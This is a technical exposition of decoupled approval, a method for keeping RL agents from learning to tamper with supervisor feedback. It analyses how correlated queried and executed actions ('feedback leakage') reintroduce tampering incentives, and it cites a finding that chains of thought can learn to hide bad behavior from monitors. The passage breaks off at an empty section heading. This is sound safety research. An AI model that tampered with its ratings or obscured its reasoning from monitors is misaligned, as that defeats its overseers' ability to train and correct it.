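# Feedback leakage in decoupled approval when queried and executed actions are correlated

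## Decoupled approval and the guarantee it gives

Decoupled approval is a method for training an agent on a supervisor's ratings when the agent's own behavior can distort those ratings. At each step, the agent samples two actions from the same policy. It carries out one (the executed action) and asks the supervisor to rate the other (the queried action, or query). Training then adjusts only the probability of the query. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* and proved that, on average, it trains the agent exactly as undistorted ratings would. The proof assumes that the two actions are statistically independent and that any distortion adds the same amount to the rating, whichever action the agent asks about.

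### Reinforcement learning from approval

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that indicates how well it did. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. Training normally searches for the policy with the highest total reward over time, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. With γ close to 1, an agent can learn to give up reward now to reach a state that leads to more reward later.

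Approval is a supervisor's rating of an action, and it should already account for the action's long-term consequences. The learning algorithm therefore doesn't need to add up future ratings. It can set γ to zero and favor the action with the highest rating at the current step, which is called myopic optimization. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same combination for language-model agents. Each action is optimized only for the reward at its own step, and any longer foresight has to come from an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

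Uesato and colleagues make the strong assumption that the supervisor knows the environment so well that picking the most approved action at every step also maximizes the true long-run return. They concede that decoupling makes the rating harder to give, because the supervisor has to imagine the results of actions the agent never took.

### Tampering and the corrupt feedback model

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the agent observes the reward its designer meant to send. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption in *REALab*, and they illustrate its failure with an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. The assistant can earn high ratings by being useful, but also by getting the user hooked on games, which makes the user's preferences easier to predict and therefore satisfy. Rohin Shah, in his *Alignment Newsletter*,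 gives a cruder version in which the assistant rewrites the file where its ratings are stored.

Both are cases of tampering, which means influencing the process that produces feedback so that observed feedback differs from true feedback. The definition does not require intent. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to separate an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep the feedback mechanism working, so they measure the discrepancy and compare it with a baseline agent's.

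Myopic optimization already removes part of the problem, since a myopic agent gains nothing from spending several steps setting up a chance to tamper later. It does not help when a single action immediately distorts the rating. Farquhar and colleagues prove versions of both claims, showing that their myopic agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards but still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive.

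To study the problem formally, Kumar and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the executed action. In their corrupt feedback Markov decision process, one step runs as follows:

1. The agent observes the current state s.
2. It executes an action a and submits a query k. In approval learning the query is itself an action.
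3. The supervisor answers with the true feedback δ(s, k), which is the approval of k in state s.
4. The environment moves to a new state s′, which depends on s and a.
5. The agent receives the observed feedback c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the corruption function.

Corruption is the observed feedback minus the true feedback. In this model, the executed action can affect the feedback only through the new state s′. The supervisor's true rating depends only on s and k, so by assumption the supervisor's judgment of the query does not change with the action the agent executed.

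The model also contains a true reward function, which is used to evaluate the agent and which the agent never observes. The feedback function δ is not part of the environment. The agent's designer chooses it, and could equally choose demonstrations or instantaneous rewards. In the textbook setting, the same reward defines success and is used to train the agent, whereas this model separates the two functions.

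Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which the model builds on, that no agent can do well without some restriction on the corruption function. They paired each environment with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption exactly hides the reversal. The agent observes the same thing in both, but any true reward it gains in one it loses in the other, so its worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

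Uesato and colleagues restrict themselves to additive, query-independent corruption. Each state s′ has a fixed offset c(s′), and the agent observes

observed feedback = δ(s, k) + c(s′).

An agent that can press a button to raise its score by a fixed amount satisfies this assumption. The amount may depend on the executed action, because that determines s′, but not on the queried action. Uesato and colleagues themselves consider the assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails, for instance, when an action raises the rating only of queries about that same action.

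### A two-action example

Uesato and colleagues construct the smallest useful case in an appendix. The agent has two actions. In every state, the desired action has an approval of 1 and the tampering action has an approval of 0, so the approval gap is 1. Executing the tampering action adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives on that step, while executing the desired action adds nothing.

In ordinary approval learning, the agent queries the supervisor about the action it has just executed, so k = a. It observes 1 + 0 = 1 when it executes the desired action and 0 + 10 = 10 when it tampers. The algorithm works correctly on the feedback it receives and so learns to tamper, even though the supervisor always rated tampering lower.

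Ordinary approval learning favors the action with the highest sum of approval and expected corruption. Uesato and colleagues show that it favors tampering when the corruption exceeds the approval gap divided by how much tampering raises the probability of reaching the corrupted state. Here the tampering action always reaches that state and the desired action never does, so any corruption above 1 would have the same effect as the 10 used in this example.

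### How decoupled approval works

One remedy would be for the agent to describe a proposed action, wait for a human to rate it, and only then carry it out. Even a tampering action would receive an honest rating, because the human rates it before the tampering happens. Uesato and colleagues use this scheme to explain the intuition behind decoupled approval, but consider it impractical because a person would have to respond before every step. Decoupled approval aims for the same effect while letting the supervisor rate queries later.

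The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents (2014), which choose actions by how an overseer would rate them. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a later version of the proposal, already separates the rated action from the executed one. The system executes most proposed actions without review. When a human operator scores a proposal, the system does not execute it and gets a new action from the learner. When announcing their drafts, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues also described counterfactual oracles as closely related. These are question-answering systems that never train on an answer a supervisor has read.

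What Uesato and colleagues added was a specific rule for choosing the query, together with an analysis of the resulting learning algorithm. Their main version builds on policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust the parameters θ of a policy π directly. It runs like this:

1. Set the policy parameters θ to zero.
2. Repeat the remaining lines for each time step.
3. Observe the current state s.
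4. Draw an executed action a and a query k independently, both from the current policy π(· | s).
5. Execute a, which leads to the new state s′, and receive the corrupted approval of k.
6. Update the parameters: θ ← θ + α × (observed feedback) × ∇ log π(k | s).

In the last line, α is the step size, a small positive number. The term ∇ log π(k | s) is the score function, the gradient of the log-probability of the queried action. Moving θ in this direction makes k more likely, so a large positive rating pushes the policy strongly towards k, and a negative rating pushes it away. The executed action enters this line only through any effect it had on the observed feedback.

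Replacing line 4 with k = a recovers ordinary approval learning exactly. In code, the algorithm that does not learn to tamper in the example differs from the one that does only by drawing a second time from the same distribution.

The queried and executed actions are drawn independently, but they can still be the same, and the published method does not prevent this. If the policy tampers with probability 0.5, the agent will both execute and query the tampering action on a quarter of steps. A policy that is almost certain of one action will execute and query that action nearly every time. The draws are still independent because, once the state and the policy are fixed, knowing one gives no further information about the other. Forcing the two actions to differ would violate independence, since the query would then carry information about the executed action.

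### The guarantee and its proof

Proposition 7 in Uesato and colleagues covers any state and any policy. It holds that, under additive query-independent corruption, the expected update of the algorithm above equals the expected update of ordinary approval learning in an environment with no corruption:

E[(observed feedback) × ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)],

where the right-hand side refers to the uncorrupted environment. The proof takes three steps.

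**Split the feedback.** Because corruption is additive, the observed feedback is δ(s, k) + c(s′), and the expected update separates into two terms:

E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′) × ∇ log π(k | s)].

The queried action comes from the same policy that would otherwise have supplied the executed action, so the first term is already the uncorrupted update. For the full update to be uncorrupted, the second term must be zero.

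**Factor the second term.** The new state s′ depends on the executed action, while the score function depends on the query. The agent drew these two actions independently, so s′ carries no information about k. Query-independence closes the other route, by which k could have entered the corruption directly. The expectation of the product is then the product of the expectations:

E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

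The proof uses independent sampling only in this step, which also requires query-independence. If either assumption fails, the factoring no longer holds in general.

**Use the score function's zero mean.** Averaged over the policy that sampled the query, the score function is

Σ π(k | s) × ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇ 1 = 0,

with the sums running over all possible queries. Probabilities always add up to 1, so changing θ cannot change their total. This step requires no assumption about corruption, only that the agent draws its queries from the policy it is updating. The second term is zero, which completes the proof.

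The average corruption is multiplied by zero, so its size has no effect on the expected update. Shah explains the result by saying that a corrupted update is equally likely to affect every action and so cancels out. This intuition is right but slightly loose, because the agent queries an action that has probability 0.9 nine times as often as one that has probability 0.1, so the more probable action receives far more of the corrupted updates. They still cancel because each update to the more probable action is correspondingly smaller.

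Decoupled approval does not require the supervisor to recognize tampering. Shah points out that when the assistant asks about rewriting the ratings file, the supervisor need only notice that this would not help the user, without realizing that it would also corrupt the feedback. This makes the guarantee attractive compared with schemes that penalize tampering, which depend on the supervisor or a detector catching every form of it.

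The proposition, however, is about averages over a single step. Uesato and colleagues distinguish the update incentive, which is the direction in which the expected training step moves the policy, from the convergence incentive, which is the policy that training settles on in the limit. For policies that mix two fixed strategies with an adjustable weight, they prove that the update incentive is aligned, meaning that the expected step never lowers expected approval. To prove convergence to the most approved policy, they need the expected return to be a concave function of the parameters, a condition that neural networks do not generally meet. Their Q-learning version, which estimates a value for each action, has a convergence proof for small problems but needs an additional correction for changes in the policy during training.

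The guarantee also does not stop the agent from tampering. An agent that explores will sometimes execute the tampering action by chance, and decoupling only ensures that training does not reinforce it on average. Shah observes that this helps little if one such action does permanent damage, for instance by overwriting the reward function's code.

### The example under decoupled approval

The two-action example shows the cancellation in numbers. The calculation here is a derivation from the published update rule, not an experimental result. Let p be the probability of the desired action, and let a single parameter θ control it through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The score function is then 1 − p when the agent queries the desired action and −p when it queries the tampering action. At p = 0.5 the four combinations of executed and queried action are equally likely:

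| Executed action | Queried action | Observed feedback | Score function | Update (before step size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired | Desired | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Desired | Tampering | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tampering | Desired | 11 | +0.5 | +5.5 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | −0.5 | −5 |

The average update is +0.25, towards the desired action, the same as it would be without corruption. In ordinary approval learning, only the first and last rows occur, each half of the time, and the average update is −2.25, towards tampering.

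The desired query receives an average observed feedback of 1 + 10(1 − p), and the tampering query receives 10(1 − p). Both averages rise when the agent tampers more often, but the difference between them stays at 1, the true approval gap. The expected update is p(1 − p) for decoupled approval and −9p(1 − p) for ordinary approval learning.

The corruption cancels on average but still adds noise. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation of a single decoupled update is about 3.7, roughly fifteen times the average update. Without corruption, the standard deviation would be 0.25. An agent that tampers often therefore needs many more steps and ratings before the correct direction can be distinguished from the noise.

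Uesato and colleagues also ran the policy-gradient algorithm on this example, using a slightly different policy with a bonus for varied choices. Over 100 runs from random starting values, decoupled approval chose the desired action more than 80% of the time in 95% of runs, while ordinary approval learning did so in none. They attribute decoupled approval's failures to very unfavorable starting points, from which the agent explored too little to learn. The formula p(1 − p) fits that explanation, because a policy that starts by choosing the desired action once in a thousand steps has an expected update in the right direction of only about 0.001.

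## What feedback leakage is and how to calculate it

The proof of decoupled approval's guarantee fails if the corruption on a step carries information about which action the agent queried. Part of the corruption can then remain in the expected update and change what the agent learns.

Feedback leakage occurs when corruption caused by executed actions systematically affects which queried actions training reinforces. An effect is systematic if it remains after averaging over many steps. For example, a tendency for tampering queries to fall on steps with inflated ratings is leakage, but one lucky rating for the tampering action is not. "Feedback leakage" is a descriptive label that Uesato and colleagues do not use. They describe their goal informally as keeping the action under optimization independent of any corruption in the feedback on it. Leakage covers every way of missing that goal, including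 the particular one they call "confounding".

### The covariance term

The calculations in this section are derivations from the published update rule, not experimental results. Write C for the corruption on a step, so that the observed feedback is δ(s, k) + C, and hold the state and the current policy fixed. The first line of the proof still works without independence:

expected update = E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[C × ∇ log π(k | s)].

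The first term is the true approval gradient. For the second, the average of a product always equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The product of the averages is still zero, as in the original proof. What remains is

expected update = true approval gradient + Cov(C, ∇ log π(k | s)).

The covariance is the exact amount of leakage on a single step. If the policy has several parameters, it has one entry for each.

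*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) uses the same identity for ordinary reinforcement learning, writing the whole policy gradient as a covariance between the reward and the score function. The true approval gradient is likewise the covariance between approval and the score function. Corruption that varies with the query therefore has the same effect on the update as approval that varies with the query.

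A second form is easier to calculate with. Let m(k) be the average corruption on steps where the agent queries action k. The covariance then equals

Σ m(k) × ∇π(k | s),

with the sum running over all possible queries. Adding the same number to every m(k) changes nothing, since the probabilities must still total 1. Only differences between queries matter. In the two-action example, where p is the probability of the desired action, the covariance is p(1 − p) × [m(desired) − m(tampering)].

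This formula holds whether the differences come from correlated draws or from corruption that depends directly on the query, as when an action raises only its own ratings. The rest of the section assumes that corruption does not depend directly on the query, so any leakage must come from correlated draws.

### The copying model

The simplest model of correlation has one parameter, the coupling rate ρ. The agent draws a query from its policy. With probability ρ it executes a copy of that query, and otherwise it draws the executed action independently from the same policy. Taken separately, the two actions have the same probabilities as in decoupled approval. Real systems may link them in more complicated ways, for instance through a shared random seed, but everything in this model can be calculated exactly.

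Let c̄(a) be the average corruption that follows when the agent executes action a. Then

m(k) = ρ × c̄(k) + (1 − ρ) × (the average of c̄ over the policy).

The second part is the same for every query and drops out. The expected update becomes the gradient of

Σ π(k | s) × [δ(s, k) + ρ × c̄(k)].

In other words, the agent optimizes true approval plus ρ times expected corruption. With ρ = 0 this is decoupled approval, and with ρ = 1 it is ordinary approval learning. Tampering wins when ρ times the extra corruption it causes is larger than the approval gap. In the running example the gap is 1 and the extra corruption is 10, so the threshold is ρ = 0.1. The expected update is p(1 − p) × (1 − 10ρ), which takes these values when the policy is undecided, at p = 0.5:

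| Coupling rate ρ | Average feedback, desired query | Average feedback, tampering query | Expected update (before step size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | +0.25 |
| 0.05 | 5.75 | 5.25 | +0.125 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | −2.25 |

At ρ = 0.05, training still moves towards the desired action, but at half the speed it would with decoupled approval. At ρ = 0.2, it moves towards tampering as fast as decoupled approval would move away from it. The value of p affects the speed but not the direction, so starting with a policy that rarely tampers doesn't prevent training from moving towards tampering once ρ is above the threshold.

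At p = 0.5, a correlation of only ρ = 0.1 is enough to cancel the supervisor's entire preference for the desired action. At that correlation, the queried and executed actions match on 55% of steps, compared with 50% when they are drawn independently.

Under decoupled approval, the size of the corruption has no effect only because the covariance is exactly zero, so any coupling makes the size matter again. If tampering added 1,000 to the feedback instead of 10, the threshold would fall from 0.1 to 0.001. A fixed coupling rate that is harmless for a weak agent could therefore become harmful if the agent discovered a stronger form of tampering.

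Leakage can also favor the desired action. Suppose the agent always executes the action it did not query. A query about the desired action then receives 11, because the agent tampers while making it, and a query about the tampering action receives 0. Training therefore favors the desired action far more strongly than true approval would, but only because tampering raises the ratings. If tampering instead lowered all feedback by 10, the desired query would receive −9 and the tampering query 0, and the same rule would train the agent to tamper. A designer who does not know whether tampering raises or lowers feedback is better off with no correlation than with negative correlation.

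### Noise and constant offsets

Even in a badly corrupted system, most of the corruption may not leak. In the running example with p = 0.5, corruption is 0 on half of the steps and 10 on the other half. With ρ = 0.2, it averages 4 on steps with a desired query and 6 on steps with a tampering query. This corruption has three parts. The overall average of 5 is a constant offset. The differences of −1 and +1 from that average are leakage. The remaining variation between steps is noise, which averages to zero for each query.

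A constant offset has no effect on the expected update. Designers of learning algorithms deliberately add such an offset when they subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward, from every reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the standard result that a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Han and Hu also allow the baseline to be random, provided it is independent of the sampled action given the input. Query-independent corruption under decoupled approval meets this condition, so it is mathematically equivalent to a random baseline.

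Leakage corresponds to a baseline that varies with the action. Thomas and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* that such a baseline can bias the gradient, because it cannot be taken outside the sum over actions. They also show how to remove the bias by training the value estimate on what is left after subtracting the baseline and then adding the baseline back. This requires knowing the baseline, which designers do when they chose it themselves. The remedy does not carry over to leakage because designers do not know the corruption an agent has caused.

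Leakage can be hard to distinguish from noise over a short period. With p held at 0.5, raising ρ from 0 to 0.2 changes the expected update from +0.25 to −0.25, while the standard deviation of a single update stays at about 3.7. A few dozen steps would not reliably separate the two cases. Over 10,000 steps, the standard error of the average update falls to about 0.04 and the difference is obvious. Collecting more data removes the effect of noise but makes the agent learn more reliably from leakage.

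The separation holds for the plain update rule, but clipping can break it. Many current systems generate actions with a slightly different version of the policy from the one they are training. They correct for this by multiplying each update by the ratio of the two versions' probabilities, and they clip that ratio to keep training stable. Han and Hu show that, with clipping, adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update, because the weighted score function no longer averages to zero. A constant offset can then influence which queries training reinforces even if the draws are independent. This is leakage in the broad sense, although the covariance with the original score function is zero. Han and Hu solve this by estimating the covariance itself, which constants do not affect. This matters for decoupled approval because Uesato and colleagues based their larger policy-gradient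 experiments on a clipped algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Their version also subtracted a learned baseline, which should have removed much of any steady offset.

A change in a policy under corrupted feedback is not by itself evidence of leakage. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two saved versions of the language model OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards, which contained no information about which answers were correct. When the later version generated the answers, its accuracy on arithmetic problems still rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the earlier version.

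Researchers disagree about what causes the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) find that clipping under random rewards makes a policy concentrate on fewer answers, but argue that this alone does not explain the gains. Mao and colleagues attribute the gains partly to abilities that the starting model already had but did not fully use. Showing leakage would require evidence that the corruption varied with the query, and a change in behavior alone does not provide it.

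### When the rating comes before the action

In what Uesato and colleagues call human-in-the-loop approval, a supervisor rates each action before the agent carries it out. This scheme has no feedback leakage, even though the rated action is the executed action (ρ = 1) and the copying model would seem to predict the worst possible leakage. The proposed tampering action receives 0 and the desired action receives 1, so the expected update is p(1 − p), as in decoupled approval.

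In the copying model, the executed action can still change the rating, but here the rating is complete before the action has any effect. Earlier tampering may have corrupted the state, but this adds the same 10 points to the rating of whichever action the agent proposes next. Given the state, this offset is constant, so its covariance with the score function is zero.

Leakage therefore requires that the query and the corruption are statistically linked, and that the feedback can still be influenced when the executed action takes effect. Decoupled approval removes the statistical link but still leaves the feedback open to influence, whereas human-in-the-loop approval keeps the link and finalizes the feedback before the action takes effect.

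The two protections can also be partial. Suppose that a fraction λ of ratings arrive after the executed action has taken effect, and that lateness is independent of the queried and executed actions. Only late ratings can be corrupted, so the agent optimizes true approval plus ρ × λ times expected corruption. In the running example, the agent learns to tamper when ρ × λ exceeds 0.1. Rating half of the queries in advance would raise the tolerable coupling rate from 0.1 to 0.2. If only 5% of ratings came late, even an agent that always executed the action it queried would learn the desired action.

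This calculation fails if lateness depends on the proposal. A supervisor might approve routine actions immediately and set strange ones aside. If the agent did not wait, every tampering proposal could receive a late rating, even if few ratings were late overall.

Rating actions before they are executed also works only if training is myopic. Executing the tampering action raises the next proposal's rating by 10, and a learner that looks ahead would credit some of that increase to the tampering action. With a discount factor γ, tampering loses 1 in approval now and gains 10γ on the next step, so it has the higher return when γ exceeds 0.1.

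Farquhar and colleagues tested myopic training on a task in which a language model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan using only the rewritten text. They built the data so that using nationality would increase the reward. When approval came from a language model that rated the rewriting step, myopic training did not produce decisions that depended on nationality. They then replaced that approval with the result of letting a frozen policy finish the task, a scheme they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and the frozen policy's decisions came to depend on it. The experiment involved a flawed task reward rather than corrupted ratings, so it supports the timing argument only by analogy. It does show that myopic training can fail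 when feedback depends on what happens after the action.

Rating actions in advance has one advantage over decoupling. Uesato and colleagues note that the agent could decline to carry out an action with very low approval, which would prevent some tampering as well as remove the incentive for it. However, rating in advance does not protect against a misleading proposal. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it, but warn that this can make it easier to win approval for a bad action. Delaying execution does not block this influence, because it comes from the query itself.

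### Update incentives and convergence incentives

Leakage bears directly on the update incentive and only indirectly on the convergence incentive.

Uesato and colleagues formally define update incentives as aligned if, in every state and at every step, replacing the current parameters with their average value after the next update does not lower expected approval. The covariance term is part of that average update, so it can change whether this condition holds. In the running example, the condition holds for ρ up to 0.1 and fails above it. Update incentives can therefore remain aligned despite some leakage, as long as the leakage does not reverse the direction of the true gradient.

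Convergence incentives are aligned if training converges with probability 1 to a policy that has the highest expected approval in every state. Zero covariance at each step is not enough to prove this.

Individual runs can go wrong even when the average update is favorable. Suppose the corruption were always 10, whatever the agent executed. At p = 0.5, a desired query would move the parameter by +5.5 and a tampering query would move it by −5, before multiplying by the step size. The average is the correct +0.25, but each update makes the queried action more likely. With large steps, a few early tampering queries could produce a policy that almost never queries the desired action again.

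*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) reports a failure of this kind for natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales updates according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy. The learned policies can converge to the best one in expectation but not almost surely, which is the gap between the two definitions. For the same family of algorithms, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the state's average value restores convergence to an optimal policy. It does so mainly by making updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance. Neither result is about decoupled approval, and the plain update may behave better, but they show that an offset that doesn't change the expected update can still change where training ends.

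In the copying model with ρ above the threshold of 0.1, the expected update points towards tampering at every value of p, so training with small steps will tend to end in tampering. Below the threshold, or with no coupling at all, the covariance describes only one step under a fixed policy, so it does not capture links that form between queries and corruption as the policy changes over many steps.

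## How the two actions come to be drawn together

A training system can accidentally lose the independence that decoupled approval needs. Within a single step, the query and the executed action may share random numbers, hidden context or reasoning text. A sampling rule or a supervisor may also make one depend on the other, and when several runs share a world, one run's query may depend on another run's action. The leaks here are calculated from the published update rule, mostly for the running example, in which tampering loses 1 in approval and adds 10 to the feedback. The experiments come from related problems in reinforcement learning, and none tested decoupled approval.

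### Shared random numbers

A computer draws an action by turning random numbers into a choice, and a seed fixes their sequence. If a system uses the same seed for both draws, with the same state and policy, the queried and executed actions are identical. This corresponds to ρ = 1 in the copying model. The system is then doing ordinary approval learning even though the code draws twice, and at p = 0.5 the expected update is −2.25 instead of +0.25.

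Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) point out in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* that people generally want a language model's output to stay the same for a given seed, because this makes it easier to reproduce results and debug. But if a developer sets one seed per step and calls the model twice, both calls return the same action, so the queried and executed actions are no longer decoupled. A cache that returns stored responses to repeated prompts can also make the two actions match. If it answers 20% of the second calls, ρ is 0.2, twice the level at which training starts to favour tampering.

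Drawing the two actions from slightly different distributions does little to keep them from matching if the draws share random numbers. In the Q-learning version of decoupled approval, Uesato and colleagues let the query and the executed action have different exploration rates, so the two distributions are not always equal. Daliri and colleagues studied how often samples from two different distributions can agree. They measure the difference by the total variation distance D, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. No method can make the samples agree with probability greater than 1 − D. Gumbel sampling, which is already common in language generation, gives each option a random number u between 0 and 1 and picks the option with the smallest −ln(u)/p, where p is that option's probability. If both draws use the same random numbers, they agree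 with probability at least (1 − D)/(1 + D), with no other communication. For D = 0.05, they agree at least 90% of the time.

In the running example, the leak shrinks only slightly. Suppose the sampler picks the desired action whenever a shared random number falls below that action's probability, which is 0.5 for the query and 0.55 for the executed action. A desired query then always coincides with a desired executed action and receives feedback of 1. A tampering query coincides with executed tampering 90% of the time and receives 9 on average. The expected update is −2.

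The effect of a shared seed can fade in longer texts. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the rewards of paired copies of a language model whose parameters differed slightly, as each copy generated its own answers to math problems. Using common seeds reduced the variance of the difference in rewards only for the smallest of three parameter changes. The paper measured rewards rather than how often the texts matched, but the result suggests that two models soon stop making the same choices from the same random numbers. This does not protect decoupled approval, because both draws come from the same model.

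Speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models, could link the draws less visibly. A small model drafts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the large model accepts or replaces it in a way that preserves the large model's own distribution. It replaces the draft with probability D, the distance between the two models' distributions. If a system reused one draft for the query and the executed action, both would keep the drafted token with probability at least 1 − 2D. With D = 0.1, one-token actions would match at least 80% of the time, although each draw on its own would have exactly the right distribution. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) extends Gumbel sampling to several drafts at once to make a match more likely. More matches mean faster generation, but decoupled approval has to avoid this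 kind of agreement.

Developers can fix this by giving each draw its own stream of random numbers. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) uses a scheme for simulated environments that would adapt well. It derives each random number from a key that identifies the event, such as which tool the agent called and how many times. A key that also recorded whether the draw was for the query or the executed action would separate the two streams and still let a developer replay a run exactly. This adds almost no overhead, though turning off caches and shared drafts for the second draw takes some extra computation.

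### Shared hidden context

The queried and executed actions can be drawn with separate random numbers and still both depend on a common variable z, such as a randomly chosen system prompt or a dropout mask, which switches off a random part of a neural network. Once z is fixed, the draws are independent. If z is unknown, a query about a tampering action is evidence that z favors tampering, and therefore that the agent also tampered on that step.

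Whether this causes leakage depends on the probability that the update uses. Suppose the update conditions on z, so that its score function is ∇ log π(k | s, z). For any fixed z, the original proof applies:

E[C × ∇ log π(k | s, z) | z] = E[C | z] × 0 = 0.

Since this holds for every z, it also holds on average. If the update ignores z, the score function is ∇ log π(k | s), which averages to zero over all contexts together but not within each one. The leak is then

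Cov(E[C | z], E[∇ log π(k | s) | z]).

Contexts that favor tampering have higher corruption, and they also produce more tampering queries, so the covariance pushes the policy towards tampering.

For example, suppose there are two equally likely contexts, and the agent chooses the desired action 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other, or half the time overall. When it queries the desired action, it is probably in the better context and tampers on 18% of those steps, so the average feedback is 2.8. When it queries the tampering action, it tampers on 82% of steps, and the average feedback is 8.2. The link between the two actions is as strong as with ρ = 0.64. If one parameter shifts the log-odds of the desired action equally in both contexts, the expected update is +0.09 when the update conditions on z and about −0.49 when it does not.

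With two actions, the equivalent coupling rate is the variance of the desired action's probability across contexts, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average of that probability. When p = 0.5 and there are two equally likely contexts, probabilities of about 66% in one and 34% in the other are enough to reach the threshold of 0.1.

The fix is to record z and reuse it during training. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) does this for a model that reasons in continuous internal states instead of words. Each attempt at a problem has its own dropout mask, and the system stores the seed that produced it. At update time, the system regenerates the mask so that it computes the answer's probability under the same conditions that produced the answer. Storing the seed and restoring the random number generator's state adds little overhead.

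A developer can't record a context they don't know about, such as an instruction that an outside model provider adds at random. In that case, the system could obtain a separate context for each draw. This restores independence, but the query may then reflect a different context from the one the agent acted in.

Sharing randomness is harmless if it affects only the environment and the agent's own choices remain independent. Sakib studies groups of attempts at the same task that share a schedule of random events, such as which tool calls fail and whether the grader makes an error. Sakib proves that sharing a schedule adds no bias when the update compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others, because the score function still averages to zero once the schedule is fixed. The proof does not cover the common practice of dividing by the group's standard deviation, which depends on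 the attempt's own reward. In Sakib's small worked example, dividing by it changed the expected update only in the third decimal place. Sharing does reduce variety, since a group of eight attempts is run on one schedule instead of eight.

### Shared reasoning text

Conditioning on a shared cause is enough only if training does not also change how likely that cause is. A reasoning language model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and training normally changes the probability of this text as well. Suppose the model writes one chain of thought r and then draws the query and the executed action independently, given r. The usual update is

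(observed feedback) × [∇ log π(r | s) + ∇ log π(k | s, r)].

The second term in brackets does not leak, because it conditions on r. The first term does, because r influenced the executed action and therefore the corruption. Once r is fixed, the query and the executed action have the same distribution, so the average feedback that follows r is

Σ π(x | s, r) × [δ(s, x) + c̄(x)],

with the sum running over all actions x. This is exactly the average that ordinary approval learning would use. Drawing the final actions separately therefore does nothing to protect the reasoning.

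Suppose that two lines of reasoning are equally likely, and that one leads to the desired action 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Average feedback is 1.9 for the first (0.9 from true approval and 1 from tampering) and 9.1 for the second (0.1 and 9). If a logistic parameter controls the choice between them, its expected update is −1.8, towards the reasoning that usually leads to tampering. True approval alone would give +0.2. The expected update to the final choice of action is still +0.09, towards the desired action, under either line of reasoning. The model therefore learns to prefer the desired action given its reasoning, but also learns to reason in a way that makes tampering more likely. If the final choice improves fast enough, both tampering and the leak disappear under either line of reasoning. Otherwise, the reasoning may shift towards tampering first.

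This kind of update is normal in language-model training. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) describes how current methods apply one reward for the final outcome uniformly to every token. The paper's method was designed to identify which reasoning steps deserve credit, but it would also block this leak. It returns to an intermediate point in a failed attempt, generates several continuations and trains only on the new text, masking the gradient on the part the continuations share. In decoupled approval, the developer would mask the gradient on the chain of thought that the queried and executed actions share.

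The drawback is that the ratings no longer train the reasoning directly. Samanta and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how much this matters. With eight responses per problem, they compared a mixture of four complete attempts and four continuations with two schemes that used only continuations. The mixture did best on most benchmarks, but the schemes also differed in how many starting points and continuations they used, so the complete attempts may not fully explain the result. In a decoupled approval system with shared reasoning, training on complete attempts would reintroduce the leak.

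Another fix is to generate a separate chain of thought for each draw, which roughly doubles the amount of text the model generates. The query and its reasoning then form one long action that is independent of the executed action and its reasoning, so the original proof applies to both the query and its reasoning. *Thinking Seeds* (2026), which restarts training from fragments of a model's earlier reasoning, relies on the same distinction between separate and shared reasoning. Rewards are independent if each continuation has its own randomly drawn fragment, but if the continuations share a fragment, they are independent only given that fragment.

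Masking may not stop every effect on the reasoning, because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* trained models against monitors that saw only their final outputs, and found that their chains of thought could still learn to hide bad behavior. One cause was the mechanism derived above, in which feedback reinforces reasoning that leads to well-rated outputs. The other was generalization, in which a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also produce safe-looking reasoning. Masking would address only the first cause. The researchers' summary, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, reports that their two mitigations made the reasoning easier to monitor, with task performance as good or better in two of three settings. The experiments did not involve tampering with ratings, but they show that feedback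 on an output can change the reasoning behind it.

### Requiring the query to differ from the executed action

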